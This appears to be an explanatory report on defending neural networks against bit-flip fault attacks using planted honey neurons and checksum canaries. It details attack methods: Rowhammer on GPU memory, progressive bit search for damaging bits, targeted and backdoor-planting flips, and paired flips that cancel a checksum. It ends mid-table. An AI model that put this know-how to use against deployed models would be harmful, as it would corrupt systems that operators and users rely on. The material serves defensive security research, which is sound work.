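# Honeypot and canary weights as a tamper signal for neural networks under fault attack

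## What is a fault attack on a neural network's weights, and what must a tamper signal do?

A fault attack on a neural network changes what the network computes by disturbing the hardware it runs on, without altering its training or inputs. The attacker can cause errors by aiming a laser at the hardware, glitching the clock signal or exploiting a weakness in the memory chips. This report is concerned with bit-flip attacks, in which these errors flip chosen bits of the model's stored parameters. About a dozen flips can reduce an accurate image classifier to guessing.

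In one line of defence, the defender accepts that some bit flips will get through and tries to draw them to weights that are being checked. The defender plants a small number of parameters that seem unusually damaging to change, then checks only those. "Sentinel weight" is an umbrella term for any weight that a defender has planted or chosen so that a change to it reveals tampering. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes the central published system. Whether such a scheme works depends on how attackers choose which bits to flip, which in turn depends on how the network's parameters are stored in memory.

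### Weights, gradients and stored bits

A typical image classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The results are called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the output.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Developers lower the loss by moving the weights against the gradient. An attacker who can compute the same gradient can use it to find where a change does the most harm.

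Weights usually start out as floating-point numbers. To save memory and time, developers often convert them to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, used a simple version. For each layer they divided the largest weight by 127 to get a step size, Δw, and rounded every weight to a whole number of steps. Memory holds only that whole number, in two's complement, a format in which the top bit of the byte counts negatively:

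w/Δw = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, so that one step is 0.005. A weight of 0.025 is then five steps, and its byte is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit reduces five steps to four, and the weight falls to 0.020. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123 steps, and the weight falls to −0.615. Flipping the top bit always moves a weight by 128 steps, slightly more than the distance from zero to the largest weight in the layer.

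That error is large but bounded, while errors in floating-point weights have no such bound. In the 16-bit format common on graphics processors, flipping the top bit of the exponent would turn the same 0.025 into about 1,638. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight was enough to break a full-precision ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. Quantized networks withstand random damage far better, so an attacker who wants to break one with few flips has to search for the right bits.

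### Rowhammer and the present threat

These attacks usually flip bits with Rowhammer. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly accessing some rows makes charge leak from nearby ones until bits there flip, so the attacker can change the victim's data without writing to it. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine and have the victim's data land near memory that the program can use, which makes shared cloud machines the natural setting.

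For a decade, researchers studied Rowhammer mostly on CPU memory, while most neural networks ran on GPUs, which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete Nvidia GPU, the A6000 workstation card. They found only eight flips, across four memory banks. One of those flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, another image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The accuracy of four other networks fell just as far.

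They shifted the victim's memory by a random distance, up to 50 times per model, so that the faulty cell held a different weight each time, rather than searching for a vulnerable weight. They reported the worst result. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the damage depended on which bit of the number flipped. Two flips at the top of the exponent were ruinous, while two in the fraction did almost no damage. The experiment also assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the memory system can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

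Nvidia advised switching ECC on in July 2025, when nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 slows machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

That advice held for about a year, until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) published *GPUThor*. They caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 work. At that density, some flips fall in the same protected block. The team counted 387 blocks with two flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two blocks with three flips, which ECC can miscorrect without raising an error. They could turn ECC on only on the A6000, where they caused about one unrecoverable error an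 hour. Each such error disables the GPU until someone resets it. They also took over the host system from an unprivileged program with ECC on.

Silent corruption of ECC-protected memory is still rare, with two cases in sixteen banks, both on the most vulnerable card. But the takeover worked by corrupting the tables that govern access to GPU memory, and an attacker who controls those tables could presumably rewrite model weights directly, without having to pick a few damaging bits.

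Nvidia has since widened its guidance. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing capacity for research, told its members that Nvidia advises operators to combine ECC with hardware isolation between the GPU and the host's memory, not to treat a driver update or ECC alone as a full fix, and to watch the counts of corrected errors for unusual rises. Those counts are already a kind of tamper signal, but they track errors in the memory chip and don't show whether a weight was hit. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* adds that Nvidia saw no flips on cards with GDDR6X memory or with HBM2e, which is common in data centres, and gives 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code.

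### Progressive bit search

An attacker can use memory faults to attack a quantized network precisely only if they know which bits to target. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan introduced progressive bit search, an iterative method for finding those bits. It assumes the attacker has the network's structure and weights, perhaps stolen through a side channel, and a small batch of inputs (128 images for CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, or 256 for ImageNet). The attacker doesn't need labels, because they can use the undamaged network's outputs instead.

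1. Run the batch through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. By the formula above, the gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight, times the step size, times the bit's place value. The top bit of a weight therefore scores 128 times as high as the lowest.
2. Within each layer, rank the bits by the size of their gradients and take the highest. A bit that is 0 can only go up and a bit that is 1 can only go down, so a flip goes ahead only where the available direction raises the loss.
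3. Flip the candidate in one layer, run the batch again, write down the loss and restore the bit. Do the same for each of the other layers.
4. Compare the losses, and flip for good the candidate that produced the highest. Return to step 1 with the damaged network, and stop when accuracy is low enough.

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a weight, and a jump of 128 steps is not small, so the attacker uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates and then chooses among them with the trial run. To be chosen, a decoy must have a gradient large enough to rank first in its own layer, and flipping it must do more damage than flipping the best candidate from any other layer.

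Rakin and colleagues reduced a quantized ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.5% to 0.1%, the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes, by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. The 13 is a median over five trials with different batches. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attack needed 11 flips on ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits, and 17 on AlexNet, an older and larger network.

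In the same experiments, training the network with one adversarial flip per batch did not harden it, because there were so many bits to choose from that some always remained vulnerable. Using four, six or eight bits per weight also made no clear difference to the number of flips the attack needed. Results like these are a good part of the case for detection, since a defender who cannot remove the weak points may still be able to notice when someone exploits them.

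Rakin and colleagues designed their search for an attacker who could flip any bit. DeepHammer, a later attack that combines a similar search with real Rowhammer faults, can flip only one bit per memory page, according to Liu and colleagues. A 4-kilobyte page holds 4,096 eight-bit weights, and once the attacker has flipped one bit in it, they can't flip any others there, even those the search ranks highly. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that DeepHammer reduced a quantized network to random guessing within 66 seconds. The limit also matters to a defender, because decoys in the same page can absorb only one flip in total.

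### Attacks that spare most of the inputs

An attacker may prefer a network that misclassifies only one kind of object, since it may stay in service for a long time, while a classifier that suddenly gets everything wrong invites an investigation. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) adapted the search to this goal by lowering the loss on a false label of the attacker's choosing instead of raising the loss on the correct labels.

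The targeted attack has three versions. The first sends inputs of every class to a single target class. The second sends one source class to one target class and ignores the effect on the rest. The third, a stealthy version, adds a loss term computed on all the other classes with their true labels, so that the search favours flips that have little effect on those classes. Flipping 27 of 88 million bits made ResNet-18 label every ImageNet picture of a hen as a goose while it kept 59.35% accuracy on the other images. That is about ten points below the quantized ResNet-18 in the 2019 experiments. Someone who tested the model on a labelled set would probably notice the drop in accuracy, but a service that receives unlabelled pictures from its users isn't running such a test.

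Backdoors are narrower still, because the network misbehaves only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Fei (2026), in *ROBBIN*, started from the bit flips that a given memory chip will produce and arranged the model's pages around them, counting unwanted flips as part of the design. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on close to 90% of triggered inputs on three commodity DDR4 chips, with accuracy on ordinary inputs above 83%. An attacker who works this way does not simply flip the most damaging bit available, so how well sentinels detect this attack is a separate question from how well they detect progressive bit search.

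### Why the defender cannot just guard the weak spots

If every search ended in the same few layers, a defender could check those layers and ignore the rest. The 2019 experiments give this idea some support. In VGG-16, a plain network without shortcut connections, 20 flips confined to the first layer reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10%, while 20 flips confined to the last layer left it at 84.61%. Later layers amplify errors introduced early. But Rakin and colleagues noted that in ResNets, which have shortcuts, the flips tend to spread evenly over the layers.

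Liu and colleagues ran the attack on the same ResNet-20 with three batches of CIFAR-10 images, each drawn with a different random seed. Twenty bit flips were enough to reduce the network's accuracy to chance. Each run flipped bits mostly in a few layers, and no layer received a flip in all three runs. The gradients depend on the input images, so an attacker with different images flips different bits, and the defender does not know which images the attacker has.

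Three runs on one small network show that a fixed set of guarded layers can miss an attack even when the attacker isn't trying to avoid them, but they are not enough to estimate how often this would happen. An attacker who knew which layers were guarded could leave them out of the search.

### Honeypots and canaries

A tamper signal for these attacks has to respond to a handful of changed bits among tens or hundreds of millions. It has to work while the model is in use, because the bits are flipped after the weights are loaded and a check of the file on disk would find nothing wrong. It cannot rely on a drop in accuracy, since a targeted attack may leave accuracy mostly intact. It is much more useful if it also locates the damage, so that the defender can restore the correct values. Liu and colleagues similarly aimed to miss almost no attacks, restore accuracy to within three points of the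 original, lose no accuracy in normal use and add very little delay.

A small set of watched weights can meet these conditions in two ways, as honeypots or as canaries. In network security, a honeypot is a decoy machine that looks worth breaking into, and it helps the defender when an attacker chooses it. A canary, named after the caged birds that miners took underground, only has to change visibly when something goes wrong and doesn't need to attract an attacker.

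Suppose a defender picks half a percent of a network's weights at random as canaries and checks them perfectly. An attack that changes 13 weights will touch at least one canary with probability 1 − 0.995¹³, or about 6%. To reach an even chance, the defender would have to monitor about 5% of all weights. A honeypot covering half a percent of the weights can do far better, but only to the extent that it attracts the attacker. If the attacker chooses bits on other grounds, the chance of detection is roughly the same as with canaries. With passive canaries, the defender can improve detection without having to attract the attacker, by monitoring either a larger share of the weights or a quantity that many weights affect.

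Shawn Shan and colleagues first brought the honeypot idea to neural networks in 2020, as a defense against adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They called the weaknesses they planted trapdoors. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to weights and kept the word. They reasoned that attackers looking for a small change to an image or a few bits to flip both want a shortcut to a wrong answer, and that a defender can plant one that is shorter and easier to find than any the network naturally has.

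Their term "honey neuron" means a neuron whose activation the defender has deliberately enlarged. In the convolutional layers of an image network, where neurons are arranged in grids called feature maps, a honey neuron is a whole map. The honey weights connect it to the next layer. The flips should land on these weights, and the defender monitors them. Lin and colleagues use the term "honeypot neurons" in their list of defences that might carry over to GPUs.

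*BitShield* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses "canary" in a different sense, for a check that isn't meant to tempt an attacker. It protects networks that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs, where a bit flip can hit the program's code as well as its weights. One of its defenses, a "checksum canary", computes a short value (a checksum) from a block of data and halts the program if the value doesn't match a stored reference.

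## How are a few weights made more sensitive without changing what the network computes?

A weight acts on the network only by multiplying the activation that feeds it, so the larger that activation is, the more a given error in the weight affects the next layer. A defender can therefore make a weight more sensitive by enlarging its input activation, but must then shrink something else to keep the network's outputs the same.

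### Why a larger activation gives a larger gradient

Suppose a neuron with activation o feeds neuron j in the next layer through a weight wⱼ. Neuron j adds up everything it receives:

aⱼ = wⱼ·o + the contributions of the other neurons

If wⱼ moves by a small amount, aⱼ moves by o times that amount. Write δⱼ for the rate at which the loss changes as aⱼ changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is then

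∂L/∂wⱼ = o · δⱼ

This is the ordinary rule for training networks. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many positions in the image, so the weight's gradient is the sum of these products over all positions.

Liu and colleagues looked for a factor in this rule that a defender could reliably enlarge. Part of δⱼ is the slope of the receiving neuron's activation function. Most image networks use ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the slope is always 0 or 1 and can't be enlarged. The rest of δⱼ is a weighted sum of error terms from the next layer. Some of these terms are positive and some negative, so enlarging them could just as well shrink the total. The remaining factor is o. Enlarging a neuron's o raises the gradients of all the weights leading out of it at once, so the defence works on whole neurons. A network also has far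 fewer neurons than weights, which gives the defender fewer things to choose and track.

### The one-shot method

The cheaper of the two methods in NeuroPots needs no training. The defender multiplies the honey neuron's activation by the expanding coefficient γ, a number greater than 1, and divides each of its outgoing weights by γ. The neuron's contribution to the next layer is the same as before:

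(w/γ) · (γ·o) = w·o

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the later layers, the loss and δⱼ are unchanged. But the activation in the gradient formula is now γ·o, so the gradient of each honey weight is multiplied by γ.

The larger gradient helps a honey weight onto the attacker's shortlist, but the weight also has to do more damage in the trial flip. Suppose a flip moves the stored weight by an amount d. For an ordinary neuron the contribution becomes

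(w + d)·o = w·o + d·o

and for a honey neuron it becomes

(w/γ + d)·γ·o = w·o + γ·d·o

The error that reaches the next layer is γ times as large. The loss may not rise by exactly γ times as much, because the later layers are not linear, but γ still makes the honey weight more likely to be selected in both stages of the search.

The argument depends on d staying the same while w shrinks. This holds for the 8-bit weights in these experiments because flipping the top bit moves any weight by 128 steps, and all the weights in a layer share one step size in the quantizer that Rakin and colleagues used. If the defender rescaled every neuron in the layer, the largest weight would shrink by γ, the step size would shrink with it, and the extra damage would disappear. The honey weights are more sensitive only because the layer's ordinary weights keep the step size from shrinking.

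With floating-point weights, the extra damage disappears even for a single neuron. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number multiplies a small weight by 65,536. If the defender has halved the weight, the error is also halved, but the doubled activation cancels this and leaves the damage unchanged. The gradient has still doubled, so the bit may get onto the shortlist, but flipping it in the trial does no more damage than before. Liu and colleagues built and tested their defence for 8-bit models. One-shot honey weights would be a weaker lure in 16-bit models like the ones Lin and colleagues attacked on a GPU.

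### A worked example

In the layer from the earlier example, one step is 0.005. A weight of 0.200 is stored as the code 40, and with an activation of 3 it contributes 0.6 to the next neuron. With γ = 2, the activation becomes 6 and the code becomes 20, or a weight of 0.100, so the contribution is still 0.6. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 128 steps, or 0.64, in either version. This reduces the original weight's contribution by 1.92 and the honey weight's by 3.84.

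With γ = 3, the division is no longer exact. A third of 40 is 13.33, which rounds to 13, and three times 13 is 39, so the connection is 2.5% weaker. A code of 1 becomes 0.33, which rounds to 0.

| Original code | γ | Stored code | Stored code × γ | Effect of a top-bit flip, in original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 40 | 40 | 128 |
| 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 256 |
| 40 | 3 | 13 | 39 | 384 |
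| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 384 |

In the last row, the weight no longer contributes to the network's output, but its byte is still in memory. Flipping the top bit of that byte does as much damage as flipping it in any other weight of the same honey neuron, so the weight can still serve as bait.

Rounding introduces an error of up to half a step in each stored code, and the enlarged activation multiplies that error by γ. Liu and colleagues compare the loss of small weights to pruning, which deletes weak connections. They found that losing these weights lowers accuracy only slightly when there are few honey neurons.

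### Embedding by retraining

A defender with the training data and the hardware to use it can instead fine-tune the network, usually for a few passes through the data, until the chosen neurons are more active. Liu and colleagues do this by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + α · (sum of L_h over the layers with honey neurons)

L_h = (1/k) · Σᵢ (oᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here k is the number of honey neurons in the layer, oᵢ is the activation of honey neuron i, and tᵢ is its target, which is γ times its activation before retraining. The task loss keeps the predictions correct while L_h pulls the honey neurons towards their targets.

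The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. A trained network has a task loss close to zero, while its honey neurons start far from their targets. Suppose the task loss is 0.05 and one honey neuron has an activation of 3 and a target of 9, for a squared error of 36. With α = 1, that error would be so much larger than the task loss that the optimizer would move the activation toward its target even if predictions became less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest a value such as 0.01, which reduces the error's contribution to 0.36, and this shrinks further as the activation approaches 9.

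In a convolutional layer, the loss averages the squared error over every position in the honey feature map. Enlarging only some of the positions, which was meant to protect accuracy, made little difference when there were few honey maps. Retraining cannot create honey neurons in the input layer, because changing the weights does not alter an image's pixels. The one-shot method can create them there because it multiplies the values directly.

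Retraining gives a weaker guarantee than the one-shot method. The combined loss doesn't force the outgoing weights to shrink by exactly γ, and the optimizer may also change other weights, so δⱼ can change. A more active neuron will probably have larger outgoing gradients, but γ no longer determines how much larger.

### Which neurons to choose

Liu and colleagues randomly choose which layers to use, which neurons within them, how highly those neurons rank by activation, and how many there are. They expected that always picking the most active neurons would work well against an attacker who knows nothing of the defence, and would reduce accuracy less, but an attacker who knew the rule could avoid those neurons. They exclude "dead" neurons, whose activation is always zero, because multiplying zero by γ still gives zero.

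In the experiments, AlexNet had honey neurons in all eight of its layers and every other network had them in ten layers, with at least two in each of these layers. ResNet-20 has only about 700 feature maps, so the minimum of 20 honey maps made up 2.8% of them. In the larger networks the share was below 1%.

A larger γ makes honey weights more sensitive, but it also lowers accuracy and makes honey neurons more active. Liu and colleagues therefore start at about 4 and lower γ until the accuracy loss is acceptable (under three points, for example) and some honey neurons are no longer among the most active in their layers. They call this activation ranking obfuscation. A neuron that was weakly active before may end up in the middle of the ranking, so an attacker who skips the most active neurons will still target some honey weights. Liu and colleagues settled on 3 for four of their six networks,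 2 for AlexNet and 1.1 for MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, whose honey weights are then only a tenth more sensitive than before.

Rescaling with a moderate γ makes a weight more sensitive than it was, but it may still be less sensitive than other weights. For example, if a randomly chosen neuron has an activation of 0.5, tripling it gives 1.5, and the weights leading out of a neighbour with an activation of 4 may still have larger gradients. A larger γ makes the lure stronger but also makes the honey neurons easier to recognize. In tests on ResNet-20, raising γ increased the trapping rate for most attacks but lowered it for an attacker who skipped the most active neurons.

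To test whether planting was necessary, Liu and colleagues also monitored the same number of naturally active neurons in ResNet-20 without enlarging them. These trapped far fewer flips. Liu and colleagues explain that a neuron that is highly active on one set of inputs may not be on another. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) object to choosing neurons at random and to using the same γ for all of them. For networks that process graphs, they instead choose neurons by gradient and scale each one separately.

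### Whole feature maps and the one-flip limit

In a convolutional layer, the honey neuron is a whole feature map because the layer uses the same weights to compute every position in it. The next layer has one kernel for each feature map it produces, and each kernel has a small filter for every input map. The honey weights are the filters applied to the honey map, one from each kernel.

This arrangement helps against an attacker who can flip only one bit per memory page, because it puts honey weights on every page the layer occupies. Liu and colleagues give the example of a layer with 256 kernels of 3 × 3 × 64 weights. At one byte per weight, a kernel takes up 576 bytes and the whole layer fills 36 pages of 4 kilobytes. Each kernel's weights are stored together, so a page contains about seven kernels. One honey map gives every kernel nine honey weights, for a total of 2,304, or about 64 per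 page. The same reasoning applies to a fully connected layer, where each receiving neuron has its own row of weights and one weight in every row comes from the honey neuron.

How the honey weights are spread across memory pages depends on the storage order. If a program grouped the weights by input map instead of output map, all 2,304 honey weights would fit on a single page, and an attacker limited to one bit flip per page could change only one of them.

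### Where the factor can go

Liu and colleagues enlarge the activation directly by multiplying the activation function's output by a factor. The cancellation is therefore exact for any activation function, apart from rounding. However, the multiplication adds an operation each time the network runs, and an attacker who reads the model might notice the factor.

The defender could avoid both by building γ into the weights that lead into the honey neuron. This works only if multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU has this property, since tripling a positive input triples the output, and tripling a negative input leaves the output at zero.

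Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had used the same property to question a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data, which is that training finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. They multiplied all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and divided those in the next layer by the same constant. The network gave the same output for every input, but the gradients of the enlarged weights shrank by that factor and those of the reduced weights grew by it. By choosing the constant, they could make the loss curve as sharply as they liked around the trained weights without changing what the network computed. The one-shot method applies this transformation to a few neurons because the defender wants the sharpness.

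Researchers call two networks related in this way "rescaling equivalent". *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) warns that a single step of ordinary gradient descent can leave two such networks computing very different functions. A honey weight is 1/γ of its former size and has γ times its former gradient, so with γ = 3 a plain gradient step changes it nine times as much relative to its size. A defender who uses the one-shot method therefore has good reason to apply it after any other fine-tuning.

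Real image networks need more care than the simple formula suggests:

- **Biases.** Many neurons add a constant, the bias, before applying ReLU. As *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) sets out, the bias has to grow by the same factor as the incoming weights.
- **Batch normalization.** This step, common in image networks, shifts and rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range, so it cancels any enlargement of the weights before it. The defender would have to enlarge the parameters that batch normalization applies afterwards.
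- **Shortcuts.** In a ResNet, some feature maps go both to the next layer and, through a shortcut, to a later one. Enlarging such a map at its source means compensating in every place that reads it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends the rescaling rule to networks with shortcuts and pooling.
- **Rounding on the way in.** If the incoming layer has a single step size, tripling one neuron's weights may take one of them past the layer's previous maximum. The step size then has to grow for the whole layer.

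### Transformers

Liu and colleagues tested convolutional networks for images and speech. Today's language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, where each position in a text draws on other positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The mathematics of rescaling also applies to large parts of them. The works that show this are about training and comparing models, so the claim that rescaled weights would also attract an attacker is an inference from the gradient argument.

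Many recent models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which computes

y = (SiLU(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up)) · W_down

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies the two branches channel by channel. The W_up branch is linear, so if the defender multiplies column j of W_up by γ, channel j of the product is also multiplied by γ. Dividing row j of W_down by γ cancels this exactly. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule for such gated layers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) derives the effect on the gradients, which shrink in the enlarged column and grow in the reduced row. Row j of W_down would therefore hold the honey weights.

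*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the same trick fails on W_gate, because multiplying the input of SiLU by γ does not multiply its output by γ. Older transformers have no linear branch and often use GELU, a smooth function with the same problem. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), the only symmetry of such a feed-forward layer is reordering its neurons. A defender could still make honey neurons there by inserting an explicit multiplication after GELU.

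The defender can also rescale weights in attention layers. Each attention head computes a set of values from the text, averages them across positions and passes the result through an output matrix. Averaging is linear, so the defender can multiply one value channel by γ and divide the matching row of the output matrix by γ. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a broader symmetry, in which any invertible matrix can replace γ within a head. If several heads share one set of values, the defender has to divide the matching row for each of those heads.

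*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirmed the predicted change in gradients on SwiGLU layers. It also reports further training of a rescaled 48-layer transformer. Standard training ended with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text) about 35 points higher than a method that corrects for the rescaling. The same model without rescaling scored about 28. This was a single run, and rescaling a few honey channels would presumably do less harm.

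The method would suit the 8-bit format that Liu and Chen (2026) used in *Rotated Robustness*, a common one for language models in which each output channel of a matrix has its own step size. The defender could enlarge a column of W_up just by multiplying that channel's step size by γ, without changing any stored codes. Each output channel of W_down contains only one honey weight, so ordinary weights would normally set the step sizes there, and flipping a bit in a honey weight would still change it by the full amount.

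Liu and Chen also give the best evidence that activations determine which weights are dangerous in a transformer. They flipped bits at random in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials. In representative failures, they found single flips that were enough to cause the collapse, all in weights that took their input from the same channel. That channel's activation reached about 6, while those of neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

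That supports the gradient argument, but it also makes a honeypot harder to get working, because the natural weak points in such a model are so extreme. Tripling an ordinary activation of 0.2 gives 0.6, a tenth of what the outlier channel reaches. A honey channel would need a much larger γ to match that, which would make it conspicuous and increase the rounding errors. The defender could watch the outlier channels instead, but an attacker can find them just as easily.

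Liu and Chen spread the sensitivity out, whereas a honeypot concentrates it. They mix the channels with a rotation and apply the reverse rotation to the weights, which leaves the output the same apart from rounding. Progressive bit search needed between 2 and 18 flips to push the perplexity of each of eight unprotected language models above 100. With the rotation, it needed 79 and 99 flips on two of them and more than 100 on the other six. Developers already use similar rotations to make language models easier to quantize. If they applied one after a defender had planted honey channels, it would spread the sensitivity of those channels over many others and largely undo the defender's work.

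There seems to be no published test of honey neurons on a transformer. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that earlier defences against bit flips concentrate on convolutional image classifiers or on untargeted attacks. The closest work is probably *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), in which Pranto, Kim and colleagues developed a training method that flattens the loss and so makes weights in general less sensitive. They combined it with NeuroPots on three convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, an attacker needed 16 or 17 flips to reduce accuracy by more than 10%, both with 30 honey neurons and the new training and with 150 honey neurons alone. The flatter loss itself makes the network harder to damage, so the comparison doesn't show how much the honey neurons contributed. They also trained a small image transformer,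 DeiT-Tiny, but did not try honey neurons on it.

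## How does a disturbed weight raise an alarm, and how often are attacks caught?

Enlarging a neuron's activation makes an attacker more likely to flip bits in its outgoing weights, but it doesn't reveal a flip. The defender needs a separate check for that, which can be very simple because it covers so few weights.

### Summing the honey weights

Liu and colleagues use a plain checksum. Before deployment, the defender adds up the honey weights and stores the total. While the model runs, the defender adds them up again, and a different total means the weights have changed. The defender keeps one total for each filter instead of one for the whole network, so a mismatch also shows which few weights need repair.

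The hardware that runs the network can do this addition without new circuitry. It mostly performs multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running total. If every input is 1, the total is the sum of the weights. The defender therefore gives the layer an artificial input in which the honey feature map is 1 everywhere and every other map is 0. The zeros remove the ordinary weights from the calculation, so each kernel returns the sum of its own honey filter. In the earlier example of a layer with 256 kernels, one pass gives 256 sums, each covering nine of the 2,304 honey weights.

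Liu and colleagues read each sum from the first position of the output map. This works only if the layer doesn't pad its input. Many convolutional layers add a border of zeros around the image, so a 3 × 3 filter at the corner overlaps only four real inputs, and the defender would have to read a position away from the edge. In a fully connected layer, a honey neuron has just one weight to each receiving neuron, and the same procedure returns that weight.

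With 8-bit weights, the sums are exact whole numbers. Flipping one bit of a honey weight changes its filter's sum by between 1 and 128, so a single flip in a filter is always detected. An undamaged filter always gives the right sum, so it never causes a false alarm. An accidental memory error in a honey weight would also trigger the check, but the defender would want to repair that anyway.

To repair tampered filters, the defender keeps a clean copy of the honey weights in a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which the processor isolates from other programs. When a filter's sum doesn't match, the defender overwrites the whole filter from the clean copy. The defender makes this copy after adding the honey neurons, so the repaired network still has its decoys.

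An attacker who could alter the reference sums could prevent the alarm, and one who could alter the clean copy could make the repair write bad weights into the model. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach neither the detector nor the copy. But they note, when discussing other defences, that newer Rowhammer attacks can break SGX, so the assumption may not hold on every machine.

### When two flips cancel

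A plain sum misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a honey filter holds the nine codes 5, −12, 20, 3, −7, 0, 14, −2 and 9, which add up to 30. Flipping the top bit of 20 from 0 to 1 subtracts 128, and flipping the top bit of −12 from 1 to 0 adds 128, so the sum is still 30 after both flips.

| Flips in the filter | Code that was −12 | Code that was 20 | Sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −12 | 20 | 30 | no |
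| top bit of 20 | −12 | −108 | −98 | yes |
| top bit of −12 | 116 | 20 | 158 | yes |
| both | 116 | −108 | 30 | no |

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes this weakness in its own checksum scheme, which covers all the weights in a network. It also reports how often flips went in each direction over 100 runs of progressive bit search on each of two networks, with ten flips per run. In ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit top bits, with 334 changing a 0 to a 1 and 666 changing a 1 to a 0. Two flips picked at random from that set would go in opposite directions about 44% of the time. In ResNet-18, 16 top-bit flips changed a 0 to a 1, 897 changed a 1 to a 0, and the other 87 flips hit lower bits, so the chance of picking two top-bit flips in opposite directions is about 3%.

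The two flips also have to land in the same filter. Li and colleagues found that small groups of weights rarely receive more than one flip, because the search scatters the flips. But they studied ordinary networks, so their finding may not apply to networks with honey neurons, which are designed to concentrate the flips.

Double hits do seem to occur. One of the attacks that Liu and colleagues list in full, on a VGG-16 with honey neurons, includes flips at weights 9,913 and 9,916 of the second layer. In a standard VGG-16, each kernel in that layer has 576 weights, nine for each of 64 input maps. If the numbering follows the usual storage order, both flips fall in the same 3 × 3 filter. The list doesn't give their directions, so they may or may not have cancelled.

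The checksum would still have flagged that attack, because other flips hit other honey filters and the alarm stays silent only if every change to the honey weights cancels. Cancellation is probably a bigger problem for the repair, because the defender leaves a filter alone if its sum matches, even though two of its weights may now be badly wrong.

An attacker who can flip only one bit per memory page can hardly make two flips cancel in the sum of a 3 × 3 filter, because the filter's nine weights occupy neighbouring bytes, which usually share a page. Against less restricted attackers, Li and colleagues use a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them, and form each group from weights that are far apart in memory. The attacker can then no longer choose a pair of flips that is certain to cancel, although two top-bit flips in the same group still cancel about half the time.

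A defender with only a few honey weights has simpler remedies. The artificial input could contain a different number at each position of the filter instead of all 1s. Two top-bit flips would then be multiplied by different numbers and never cancel. The defender could also skip the sums and compare each honey weight with the clean copy, which catches every change. Liu and colleagues mention a bit-by-bit check as an alternative to the checksum.

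### From single flips to whole attacks

The checksum catches almost any flip that lands in a honey weight, so detection depends mainly on whether at least one flip hits a honey weight. If each flip does so with probability p, independently of the others, an attack of n flips goes undetected with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

For passive canaries that cover 0.5% of the weights, the chance p of catching a single flip is 0.005, which gives a 6% chance of catching a 13-flip attack. For honey weights, 0.7 is a reasonable value of p, since Liu and colleagues measured an average trapping rate of 72.3% against DeepHammer, the attack with one flip per page. With p = 0.7, the defender catches a five-flip attack with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, but a single flip only 70% of the time.

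| Chance that a flip lands in a watched weight | 1 flip | 3 flips | 5 flips | 13 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
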